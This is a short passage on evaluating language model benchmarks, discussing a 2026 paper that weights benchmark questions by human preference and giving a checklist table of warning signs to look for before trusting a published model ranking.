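*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) fits a benchmark to human preferences by learning a weight for each question. This should help predict which model people will like, but people may like a confident answer that turns out to be wrong. A better test would score the same models with strict and lenient metrics and compare both rankings with results from real work. Such evidence is hard to find, so the choice of metric still has to depend mainly on how much a failure would harm the user.

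### What to look up before trusting a published ranking

| What to look up | Sign that something is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The exact scoring rule | The page gives a name such as "accuracy" or "success rate" but no matching rule, cutoff or number of attempts |
| The number of tasks and successes | The lead comes from a handful of tasks, or most models score close to zero |
| Rank intervals or paired tests | The page gives scores to two decimal places and no measure of uncertainty |
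| What the intervals cover | They are very narrow because the evaluator counted every prompt wording or repeated run as a separate task |
| The ranking under other rules | There is only one ranking, or the alternatives only reweight measures that already agree |
| The influence of single tasks | Leaving out one or two tasks changes the leader |
| The conditions of each run | Effort settings, output limits or providers differ between models, or some models have missing results |
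| Checks on the judge model | Nobody compared its verdicts with human marks, or the page gives only an overall agreement rate and not one for each model |
| Raw outputs or marks for each task | Only the totals are public, so nobody else can re-score them |
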